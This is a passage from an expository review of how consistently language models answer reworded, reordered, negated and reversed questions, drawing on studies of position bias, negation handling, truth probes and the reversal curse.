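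In 158 cases where rewording had flipped the answer, the researchers removed the change in this feature. On average, this undid 45 per cent of the shift between yes and no, and in 23 cases it restored the original answer. Switching the feature off for every question reduced the flip rate from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The formality of the question therefore acted as a response bias. A few of these flips may be reasonable, since a radiologist might also apply a stricter standard to "radiographic evidence" than to "a big heart".

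### Reordering the options

Reordering the answer options clearly leaves a question's meaning unchanged. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that GPT-4 changed its answer to one question from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when they reordered the options. For each question, they used the known correct answer to look for the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On a test of abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57 per cent with the original order, 80 per cent with the most favourable orders and 27 per cent with the least favourable. Across five tests, the gap between best and worst scores ranged from about 13 to about 75 percentage points and was largest for InstructGPT, an older model.

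These figures exaggerate how unstable a typical answer is, because occasional slips add up over many attempts. Four options can appear in 24 orders. A system with an independent 5 per cent chance of slipping on each order would get at least one order wrong for 71 per cent of the questions it knew.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to the same position in every question of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The open model llama-30B scored 53.1 per cent with the answers in their original positions, 68.2 per cent when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2 per cent when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best when the correct answer was always C and worst when it was always D.

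An option's letter normally matches its place in the list, so the researchers also tried to separate the two. When they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, GPT-3.5's bias hardly changed. When they removed the letters and asked the model to write out its chosen option, the bias fell by about four-fifths and accuracy stayed almost the same. They concluded that models mainly favour certain letters, and that position also has an effect, but an irregular one.

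Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about commercial models in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They reversed the letters and the order of the options separately and counted how many answers changed. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the letters did in 17 of 18 comparisons. On one test with two options per question, the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2 changed every answer when the options were swapped but the letters stayed in place. Each model must have picked the same slot whatever it contained, so these answers contain no information about what the model knows. Swapping only the letters changed 4 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger model's, which shows that the smaller model was following the position and the larger one the letter.

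Most results are less extreme. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, gave four models 451 unpublished exam questions from a university biopsychology course. Each question had three options, which the researchers presented in all six possible orders. Llama3-70b made the same choice in every order for 90 per cent of the questions, but Yi-34b did so for only 49.4 per cent. This stability is a different property from accuracy, since Yi-34b was nearly as accurate as Llama3-70b, with 84 per cent correct against 90. Yi-34b was also more accurate than the smaller Llama3-8b, which kept its choice more often.

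Slips add up here too. If a system slipped on 11 per cent of the orders, with each slip independent of the others, it would give the same answer in every order for only about half the questions.

### When a small lead is not enough

Zheng and colleagues propose a formula for these effects. The probability that a model picks an option is proportional to the product of two numbers, how much it favours the option's letter and how likely it finds the option's content. They call the second number the model's "true belief about the option content". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each option gets a score for its content plus a score for its letter or place, and the model is most likely to pick the option with the highest total.

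Suppose a question has two answer options. Let *m* be the correct answer's lead over the wrong one based on content alone, and let *b* be the bonus for whichever option comes first. The correct answer's total lead is *m* + *b* if it comes first and *m* − *b* if it comes second. The model picks the correct answer whenever this total is above zero, so reordering the options changes its choice whenever the absolute value of *m* is smaller than *b*.

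Suppose *b* is 0.8. If the correct answer leads by 1.5 on content, its lead becomes 2.3 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so the model is right in both orders. If it leads by 0.3, its lead becomes 1.1 or −0.5, and the model is right only when the correct answer comes first. Likewise, if the wrong answer leads by 0.3 on content, the model is wrong only when that answer comes first, and if it leads by 1.5, the model is wrong in both orders.

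These leads are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one option's probability to the other's. If the positions had no effect, a lead of 1.5 would give the correct answer a probability of 82 per cent, and a lead of 0.3 would give it 57 per cent. A bonus of 0.8 is a substantial bias, since it more than doubles the first option's odds.

An experimenter who has the probabilities can calculate *m* by averaging the correct answer's lead over the two orders, which cancels the bonus, and *b* by halving the difference between the two leads. With four options, Zheng and colleagues rotate the contents through the letters so that each content appears once with each letter, then average the log-probabilities for each letter. They do this for a small share of the questions, such as 5 per cent, and use the resulting letter preferences to correct the model's answers to the rest.

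If a defender of the unified knower could choose a new value of *b* for every question, the model could explain any pattern of answers. But correcting for the letter preferences measured in one subject also reduced the bias in others, for example from the humanities to the sciences. A preference that carries over in this way is a true response bias, which a noisy unified knower can have.

The same sum can describe rewording. For a yes/no question about an X-ray, *m* is how strongly the image favours yes, and a formal wording subtracts from it. For a multiple-choice test scored by log-probability, each option gets a bonus that depends on how familiar its phrasing is. An experimenter can estimate a general preference for the letter A from a few questions, but has to measure the familiarity bonus separately for each answer because it varies with every phrase.

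### Order effects in newer models

The models in these early studies are several generations old. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment of moving the correct answer to a fixed position, using more recent models and questions from MMLU. Each model answered both directly and with the instruction "Let's think step by step", which leads it to write out reasoning first. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer.

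| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning reduced the effect in most models, but not in GPT-5.2, and it made DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly worse. With DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode on, in which it reasons at length before answering, the position of the correct answer made almost no difference. In the margin model, reasoning could increase the content lead or reduce the bonus for position, and accuracy figures cannot show which. They also don't show how many individual answers changed, since a model can keep the same accuracy while getting different questions wrong in each arrangement.

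The effect was often larger outside English. On questions from a translated version of MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning, the gap for GPT-5.2 grew from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and for Qwen3-32B from 2.9 to 29.5 in Arabic. A unified knower's state about a fact does not depend on the language, so its content lead should be the same in both languages unless it has trouble understanding the translated question. Its preference for certain letters or positions could also be much stronger in some languages. A defender of the unified knower would need to show which explanation is correct, because the model may instead know some things in English that it cannot recall in Chinese.

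Reasoning before answering does not always reduce the effect of option order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models, with 8 or 9 billion weights, to choose between options that differed in risk, and estimated how much position contributed to their choices. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimated bias grew from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3, it changed direction. Reasoning also tended to make the choices more predictable from the options' content, so a larger bias does not necessarily mean that more choices depended on the order. The models were stating preferences, and reasoning may help more with questions that have a correct answer.

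Position can also have a small effect that only a very large test would detect. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), researchers gave Claude scenarios about military escalation with five possible responses in random order. Claude chose the first response in 22.1 per cent of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an even split. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference across so many answers, but a slight bias that affects only the closest decisions could.

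### Are confident answers stable?

The margin model makes precise predictions for the confidence test, which checks whether contradictions disappear as a language model becomes more certain. With a bonus of 0.8, order can change the answer only if the content lead is below 0.8, which means that the language model's probability for its preferred answer, with the effect of position removed, is under 69 per cent. In a single order, the bonus can raise that probability to as much as 83 per cent for an answer that will still flip. A bonus of 0.8 cannot produce 90 per cent for one answer in one order and 90 per cent for the other answer in the other order. That result would require a much larger bonus or a content lead that changes with the order.

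Several results suggest that models change their answers more often when they are less confident or less accurate. When Zheng and colleagues corrected only for models' preferences for certain option letters, the predictions that changed were usually low-confidence ones, and the new answer was usually the model's second choice. Wei and colleagues found that the four stronger models in their study changed more answers in the MMLU subjects where they were less accurate. The pattern was weaker in the two smaller Llama 2 models, which did poorly in nearly every subject. In the biopsychology test, Llama3-70b kept the same choice in all six orders for 94 per cent of the questions it got right but only 57 per cent of those it got wrong. For Yi-34b, the figures were 57 and 10 per cent.

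Accuracy is a rough substitute for confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong, but it is useful in practice. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared direct questions with versions broken into smaller steps, and found that a model's answers were much more likely to be correct when they agreed. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, but even among the most accurate models, agreement reached only 59.7 per cent on a test whose questions require several facts.

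In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase questions so that other models would get them wrong, while keeping the meaning the same. They tested the paraphrases only on questions that the model being tested had first answered correctly. A single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer wrongly on 4.5 to 9.9 per cent of questions, depending on the question set and the version of the paraphrasing model. When given five paraphrases of each question, GPT-5 got at least one wrong on 12 to 26 per cent of questions. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B failed on 30 to 48 per cent after a single paraphrase. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because they do not choose their words to cause mistakes.

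In the set where one paraphrase made GPT-5 fail on 9.9 per cent of questions, five independent attempts with the same chance of success would make it fail at least once on about 41 per cent. The actual figure was 26 per cent, so the failures were concentrated on certain questions, while GPT-5 kept answering others correctly despite repeated rewording. We would expect this if GPT-5 favoured the correct answer narrowly on some questions and strongly on others. It would also happen if GPT-5 could access some facts only through certain wordings, so this result alone does not show whether GPT-5 is a noisy unified knower or a fragmented one.

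The margin model has more difficulty explaining one finding. When Zheng and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over several arrangements of the options, instead of correcting for letter preferences alone, some of its high-confidence predictions changed too, and it more often switched to the option it had originally ranked last. A fixed bonus for each letter should rarely have such a large effect. In these cases, the arrangement seems to have changed how the model evaluated the content.

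### What a single answer can tell us

These experiments show that we can't read a model's belief directly from a single answer. If llama-30B picks option A, the letter may have influenced the choice as much as anything the model has learned about the question. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, since the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. Anyone who says that a model gave an answer because it knows the fact, or got it wrong because it doesn't, should first check that the answer stays the same when the wording and the order of the options change.

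A noisy unified knower can explain much of the rest. It can have one state about each fact and still favour the letter A, answer formal questions more cautiously or give higher probabilities to familiar phrases. People's answers to survey questions also depend on the order of the options. To learn what such a system takes to be true, an experimenter would average over wordings and orders until these biases cancel out. The average is meaningful only if the content lead is roughly the same in each version, and an average can be computed whether or not it is.

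*Tampered ML* (2026) asked recent models to choose between a machine-learning study's original design and a version with a planted flaw. The models often chose the original when the options were in one order but not the other. To test whether they had missed the flaw and chosen correctly by luck, the researchers had another model read the explanations given with these correct choices. Over 86 per cent of the explanations from the more capable models identified the planted flaw, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 92 per cent.

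These models were assessing a text they were given, not recalling a fact from their weights, but the case shows that the margin model leaves two explanations open. A model may have detected the flaw in both orders but given it too little weight to overcome its preference for one position. It would then have a single, narrow lead, as a noisy unified knower could. Or it may have detected the flaw in only one order, so that the order determined what information it used. The explanations the model gave when it chose wrongly would help distinguish the two.

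## Asking a question and its negation

Negating a question is a harder test of a unified knower than rewording it, because the correct answer changes and the system has to work out the new one from what it knows. If it takes Madrid to be the capital of Spain, it must name a different city when asked for a city that is *not* Spain's capital.

Language models fail with negation in three ways. They may give the same verdict on a claim and its denial. They may give the same answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" And probes that identify true sentences from a model's internal activity may stop working when the sentences contain "not". These failures differ in strength as evidence against a unified knower. A model that rejects both a claim and its denial has contradicted itself, but a model that answers "Madrid" twice may have misread an odd question,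 and a probe can fail because researchers trained it on too narrow a set of sentences.

### Judging a claim and its denial

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, compared models' verdicts on texts with and without a "not". They took the texts from existing tests in which a model must say whether a text is hallucinated, meaning false or in conflict with the information supplied. GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each text to reverse the correct verdict. Three further runs of GPT-4o checked the results, and the researchers kept the 1,950 of 6,257 texts that passed all three checks, then inspected them by hand.

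Since each negation reverses the correct verdict, a consistent judge would be as accurate on the negated texts as on the originals. Llama-3-8B judged 78 per cent of 400 dialogue responses correctly, but only 45 per cent of their negations. A model that is right about a text and wrong about its negation has given both the same verdict, so Llama must have contradicted itself in this way on at least 33 per cent of the pairs. A unified knower that randomly misreported its own view 5 per cent of the time would contradict itself on fewer than 10 per cent.

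Slips alone therefore can't explain the result, but a response bias might. The models tended to call negated texts hallucinated, so they often rejected both a claim and its denial. Some of these verdicts may also have been reasonable. If someone asks where an actor was born, "He was not born in Leeds" could be true but still a poor reply, and a model might reject it for that reason. The four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and they could usually check the text against information in the prompt. The study is better evidence of how small models handle the word "not" than of what facts are in their weights.

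### Early tests with incomplete sentences

Researchers first noticed that models can give the same answer to a sentence and its negation when they studied models that fill in a missing word. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added a negation to the sentences that Petroni and colleagues had used to test models' knowledge of facts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". The word's log-probability was −0.5 after "can" and −0.3 after "cannot", so BERT gave it a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence.

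In the largest group, of about 20,000 facts, BERT-large's top word stayed the same for 45 per cent of the sentences when they were negated. For a version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89 per cent. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly chose words that often occur with the subject of the sentence and ignored the negation.

These figures include sentences that the model had completed wrongly to begin with, so they partly measure repeated guesses. The format also makes it hard to say what a good completion would be. After "The capital of X is not", BERT's highest-ranked words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which are sensible continuations but don't show whether it can identify the capital.

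Kassner and Schütze then trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It correctly completed about 90 per cent of the sentences from its training text but only 20 per cent of new ones. When they fine-tuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right. Filling in blanks had not taught the model to use "not" correctly, but it learned easily when trained on a task that depended on the word.

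### Repeated answers in recent models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested eight newer models on 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing test sets, two on facts, two on reasoning about fictional people and two on images. Each pair consisted of an ordinary prompt and one containing "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The researchers scored each model only on the items where it had answered the ordinary prompt correctly, between 32 and 54 per cent of the total, and counted how often its answer changed on the negated prompt.

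The table shows these rates in per cent, with separate figures for the two sets of facts in the last two columns. PopQA consists of questions, while RippleEdits consists of sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".

| Model | All test sets | PopQA | RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1 | 40.8 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4 | 58.1 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6 | 68.2 | 44.8 |
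| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.9 | 43.3 | 13.5 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 46.0 | 56.2 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 51.0 |

In the remaining 37.4 to 71.1 per cent of cases, the model gave the same answer to the negated question as to the original. These rates are far too high to be explained by occasional slips, and lucky guesses can't account for much of them, because most of the questions ask for a name or another specific answer.

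The models did respond to the negation. When they changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87 to 98 per cent of cases. They also tended to give the same answer to different negated questions. A model that usually says Paris when asked what is not a country's capital will usually be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they gave most often to negated questions.

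GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the models under test, judged whether each answer had changed. Three of the researchers checked a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, and their majority verdict matched Luna's in 98 per cent of cases. The scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the high rates.

### How "not" changes the answer inside a model

The researchers traced the effect of the negation through Gemma 3-12B, mainly using questions on which it had successfully changed its answer. A model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and units called neurons then transform the information at each position. By copying parts of the model's activity from the ordinary prompt into the negated one, or the other way round, the researchers could see which parts affected the answer. They describe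 roughly this sequence for "What is not the capital of Spain?":

1. In the early layers, "not" changes how the model represents the words that specify the kind of answer, "the capital of". In the middle layers, this change reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There it shifts the model's activity in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The researchers call this shift the negation signal.
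2. Attention heads that would normally retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain", so the original answer loses support.
3. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
4. Certain neurons promote a particular city, such as Paris. They tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was.

When the researchers subtracted the negation signal at one layer, Gemma returned to its original answer in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent without the subtraction. The same subtraction had a smaller effect in Qwen3.5-9B and almost none in Llama 3.1-8B, although neither model was tested at its most sensitive layer. Restoring just five attention heads and 256 neurons to their state under the ordinary prompt brought back Gemma's original answer in 56 per cent of cases. Restoring random sets of the same size shifted its preference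 much less.

The researchers contrast this mechanism with a line of work on how people understand negation that goes back to the psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase in 1972. In these accounts, people first represent the content without the negation, then use that content to decide what to exclude. Someone following these steps would recall Madrid and rule it out. Gemma instead weakens its recall of Madrid and promotes a favourite city, without reliably checking that this isn't the city to exclude.

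A unified knower would answer both questions from what it knows about Spain's capital, but Gemma can correctly answer "Paris" without using the fact that Madrid is the capital. One of the training experiments shows this. After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to give particular alternatives, it changed its answer on 97 per cent of the PopQA items, up from 58. But about 92 per cent of its answers in each category were now the same answer. When that answer was also the one to exclude, the model changed its answer even less often than before fine-tuning, in 19 per cent of cases instead of 34.

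The contrast with people is less secure, because psychologists disagree about how people understand negation. Later studies suggest that people don't always represent the positive content first, and that context and the available alternatives shape their understanding from the start. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, cite neuroscience research for the view that people build a representation of the negated phrase itself, so that "not gas" comes to mean something like "solid or liquid". They found signs of this process in Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The middle layers promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", in over 80 per cent of their examples, but showed signs of suppressing the original concept in only about 30 per cent.

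### Why the correction fails

When Gemma wrongly repeated its answer under the negated prompt, the mechanism was active but too weak. When Gemma changed its answer, one attention head gave 36 per cent of its attention to words such as "Spain" under the ordinary prompt and 9 per cent under the negated one. In the failures, that share fell only from 38 to 17 per cent. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons made Gemma abandon its repeated answer in about 41 per cent of the failures.

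Zhou and colleagues attribute more of the error to a competing process. They gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer was the more probable one for 92 to 97 per cent of the prompts without a negation but only 45 to 58 per cent of those with one. Yet in at least 95 per cent of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the relative probabilities in the right direction. When the researchers blocked attention to most of the prompt in the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. They infer that attention heads in these layers promote words that commonly go with the prompt, such as "frog" after "amphibian", and so override a correction the model has already made.

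The improvement may be a little overstated, since the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they tested it on. About a third of the answers were still wrong. But in both studies, "not" usually moved a model's probabilities in the right direction, though often not far enough.

### Repetition rises with confidence

The confidence test sets an upper limit on how often a model that is merely unsure of Spain's capital should answer "Madrid" both when asked for the capital and when asked for a city that is not the capital. Suppose that each time it is asked either question, the model selects Madrid as the capital with probability *c* and another city otherwise. When asked what is not the capital, it names any city except the one it has selected. It can answer "Madrid" to this question only when it has selected another city, so it repeats "Madrid" with a probability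 of at most 1 − *c*, which is 10 per cent when *c* is 0.9 and 1 per cent when *c* is 0.99.

The experiments found the opposite trend. Across the six open models, repetition was more common when the model gave its original answer a higher probability. The strength and shape of this relationship varied between models, but uncertainty about the facts alone would not produce it.

A version of the margin model that described the effects of option order fits better. Suppose that "not" reduces the original answer's lead over its nearest rival by a roughly fixed amount, say 3 in log-odds. If Madrid leads by 5, it is still ahead by 2, and the model repeats it. If the capital of a lesser-known country leads by only 2, it falls behind by 1, and the model changes its answer. A large lead for the correct answer helps the model keep it when someone reorders the options, but makes the model more likely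 to get the negated question wrong.

The researchers based their remedy on the same reasoning, training Gemma to make a larger correction when it was more confident of the original answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58 to 97 per cent on PopQA and from 47 to 85 per cent on the other five test sets. Accuracy on the ordinary questions barely changed, so the model evidently retained the information needed to answer them.

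One further test did not support the simplest version of this explanation. If well-known answers survive negation because the model retrieves them more strongly, the attention heads that retrieve them should give more support to the original answer in the cases where the model later fails by repeating it. The researchers found no sign of this in any of the four models they examined. Confidence predicts repetition, but they have not shown exactly where in the model the extra support comes from.

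If the models understood the question, these results count against a confident unified knower as well as an unsure one, because a knower that was certain about Madrid would have the best possible reason to exclude it when the question is negated. Response bias can't reconcile the results with a noisy unified knower either, because it is by definition independent of the question's content, and here the models favour whichever answer they most strongly connect with the question. A model may well have stored a link between Spain's capital and Madrid, and that link may even explain both of its answers. But the link favours "Madrid" even when the question asks for something other than the capital, so it doesn't work like the belief that Madrid is the capital.

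### Might people misread the question too?

This assumes that the models took the negated questions literally. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless correct answers, and people rarely have a reason to ask it. Someone who found it in a quiz might assume that the "not" was a misprint and write "Madrid". Her answer wouldn't contradict her beliefs, because she was answering the question she thought the quiz's writer meant to ask.

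*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* reports no human baseline, so nobody knows how often people would give the same answer to these questions. The filtering did not remove odd questions either, because the researchers told the model that checked them to judge grammar, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility". When three of the researchers checked 240 of the questions themselves, all three agreed on whether the negation applied to the whole question in only 77 per cent of cases. Many of the disagreements concerned "never", which can suggest a claim about all of history. Misreading might even help explain the link with confidence, since a reader who finds an answer obvious may be quicker to assume that it is the answer wanted.

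Other results suggest that misreading is not the whole explanation. As the table shows, every model changed its answer less often on the RippleEdits sentences than on the PopQA questions. A sentence such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" contains no strange question for the model to correct. However, the two sets cover different facts, and the RippleEdits sentences are hardly natural either. Zhou and colleagues used prompts closer to ordinary English. Few people would misread "An animal that cannot fly is a", yet models completed it with "bird". But those models were continuing a text rather than answering somebody, so the completion is weak evidence of what they take to be true.

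The paper also doesn't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering. This could make a large difference, since a model that writes out its reasoning may pick up the "not" and check its answer against the question. The rates for these two models may therefore not apply when they reason first.

An experimenter could separate misreading from contradiction by asking the model to "name a city that is not the capital of Spain", which is a normal request with the same correct answers as the negated question. If the model still said "Madrid", the error would be hard to attribute to awkward wording. Until someone runs that comparison, with people as well as models, the high rates at which models repeat their answers are good evidence that they handle negation poorly and weaker evidence that they lack a single state about the fact.

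### Truth probes and negated sentences

Looking inside the model might avoid the problem of odd questions. If a model has one state that determines how it judges both a claim and its denial, a probe that reads this state should work equally well on sentences with and without "not".

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that it did not, in the tests mentioned earlier. In the first test, on the model LLaMA-30b, most of the probes did worse than chance, so they tended to classify true denials as false. The probes still did poorly on negated sentences about science even after training on the positive version of every test sentence and on 550 negated sentences about companies.

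Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that looks for a measure that is coherent under negation, without using labels of true and false. The method penalises (1 − *p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the values given to a sentence and its negation, so that the two add up to one. A second penalty keeps both values from being 0.5. The measures it found met these conditions almost perfectly but distinguished true sentences from false ones with an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent, so they evidently tracked something other than truth.

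In reply, Bürger and colleagues proposed in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that a model's activity varies with truth along two directions. Along the general direction, true sentences lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation, while along the polarity direction, true and false sentences swap sides when they contain "not". If a probe gives the general direction a weight *g* and the polarity direction a weight *h*, its signal is *g* + *h* on positive sentences but only *g* − *h* on negated ones. It therefore fails on negated sentences if the weights are equal and labels them backwards if *h* is larger. Training only on positive sentences can't distinguish the two directions. Their classifier, which allows for both, identified simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

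Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the polarity direction dominated in early layers and the general direction in later ones. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1-8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 classified the negated sentences almost exactly backwards, while probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds. Bürger and colleagues had studied a layer near the crossover, so their two directions seem to describe one stage in the model's processing.

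This can't be the full explanation for the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their readings from late layers. The model they used may be part of the reason. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained simple probes on positive sentences in six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed in all six subjects with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded in four with Llama 3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency lay in the weaker models, not the probes.

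Their standard for success was low, since a probe only had to do better than chance. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1-8B, that layer was close to the crossover that Poulis and colleagues describe, so a later layer might have done better in the remaining two subjects. Still, the results make a failed probe weaker evidence that a model has no consistent representation of truth. In more capable models, a simple probe at a suitable layer can often find a representation in which a claim and its denial are opposites.

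The middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B distinguish true denials from false ones, yet it was the model that most often repeated its answer when a question was negated, in 71 per cent of cases. The two experiments used different sentences, and recognising a true denial is easier than producing one. But the comparison suggests that a model can contain the information a unified knower would need and still answer without using it.

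## Facts that can be recalled in one direction only

A reversed question asks about the same fact but swaps the cue and the answer. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" gives his name and asks for hers, and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" does the opposite. A unified knower should be able to answer both. Language models often learn to answer only one, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse.

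A reply of "I don't know" about the son counts against a unified knower, even though it is not a contradiction, because a unified knower's knowledge of the fact would include both names.

*Dogs are mammals* does not imply *mammals are dogs*, so a system that reversed every statement it read would learn many falsehoods. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid test must reverse the relation along with the names, as in "mammals include dogs". If the answer is a person, the description in the question must also fit only that person.

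### Teaching models invented facts

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the models on facts about fictional people to control what the models had learned. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. For 30 of these people, every training sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30, every sentence put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. Facts about another 30 people appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

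The researchers then asked about the one-directional facts in new wordings. When the questions followed the training order, GPT-3-175B, the largest model, gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of the descriptions that had come first in training, and the right description for 50.0 per cent of the names that had come first. (The second figure is lower partly because of the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word.) When the questions reversed the training order, the model scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent.

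Slips and lucky guesses cannot explain this difference. In 12 training runs with four sizes of GPT-3, the log-probability of the right name was never significantly higher than that of a random name, and in 11 of the 12 it was slightly lower.

This comparison has a weakness, because fine-tuning also teaches a model which names to give as answers. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They compared the probability the model gave to the right name with those it gave to three wrong ones. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. Whatever the question, it always gave higher probabilities to names that had followed a description in training. This response bias could hide a weak link between the description and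 the right name.

Two other tests suggest that there was no such hidden link. In a supplementary experiment, Berglund and colleagues kept the name the same and varied the description before it, which cancels any general preference for particular names. Llama-7b predicted the name no better after the right description than after wrong ones, though this test covered only one fact and trained a prefix to the prompt instead of the model's weights. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) describes a test that removed the bias by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce random names from the data set, so that it had practice giving every name as an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model still could not go from a description to the right name, even with 16 attempts at each question.

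Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with instructions. They trained some Llama models on sentences of the form "Answer *this question* with *this answer*" and others on "Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*", which asks for the same behaviour. Models trained with the question first later gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time, while those trained with the answer first did so less than 7 per cent of the time, a rate the researchers attributed to chance. More training data, other training settings and larger models did not help.

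A fine-tuned model that can correctly describe Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time* almost always fails to name her when asked who directed it. If the model gave the correct description because it knew who she was, in the way a unified knower would, it should be able to answer the second question too.

### Celebrities and their parents

The Tom Cruise example comes from a separate test of facts that GPT-4 learned in its ordinary training. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79 per cent of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents. It named the celebrity for only 33 per cent, even though they asked about each parent ten times and counted one correct answer as a success.

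This is weaker evidence, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suppose that most of the relevant text names the celebrity before the parent, which would make these results another case of the reversal curse, but they could not check this.

The way they chose the pairs also exaggerates the contrast. They kept only the parents whom GPT-4 had named, so its forward score is 100 per cent by construction. But selection cannot explain the whole drop. If GPT-4 were equally good in both directions over the full list, and success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would still have named the child for 79 per cent of the selected pairs. Any positive correlation would make that figure higher.

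GPT-4 may also have withheld some answers. Developers train chat models not to reveal information about private individuals, and this training may have affected GPT-4's answers about celebrities' parents. To check, the researchers tested Llama base models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The two questions may also differ in difficulty because a celebrity's name usually identifies one person, while a parent's name may not. The researchers' prompt gives Sarah Johnson as the mother of the actor Aaron Taylor-Johnson, but many women have that name. Someone who knew the actor's family well might not think of him when asked to name a child of Sarah Johnson. Berglund and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so we don't know how large the drop would be for someone who had learned the same facts.

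### Why training strengthens one direction

Training a model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" adjusts its weights so that the description becomes more probable after the name. The name also becomes more probable at the start of a text, but the sentence never requires the model to predict the name from the description.

Probability theory does connect the two directions. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a name given a description is

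P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description).

Suppose there are 100 equally common names, and the model gives Barrington's description a probability of 0.9 after her name and 0.001 after each of the other 99. The probability that the description belongs to her is then 0.9/(0.9 + 99 × 0.001), or about 90 per cent. The forward links therefore contain enough information to answer the reversed question. But this calculation requires trying the description with every name, which a model does not do when it predicts its next token. It starts from the description, which training has not linked to any name.

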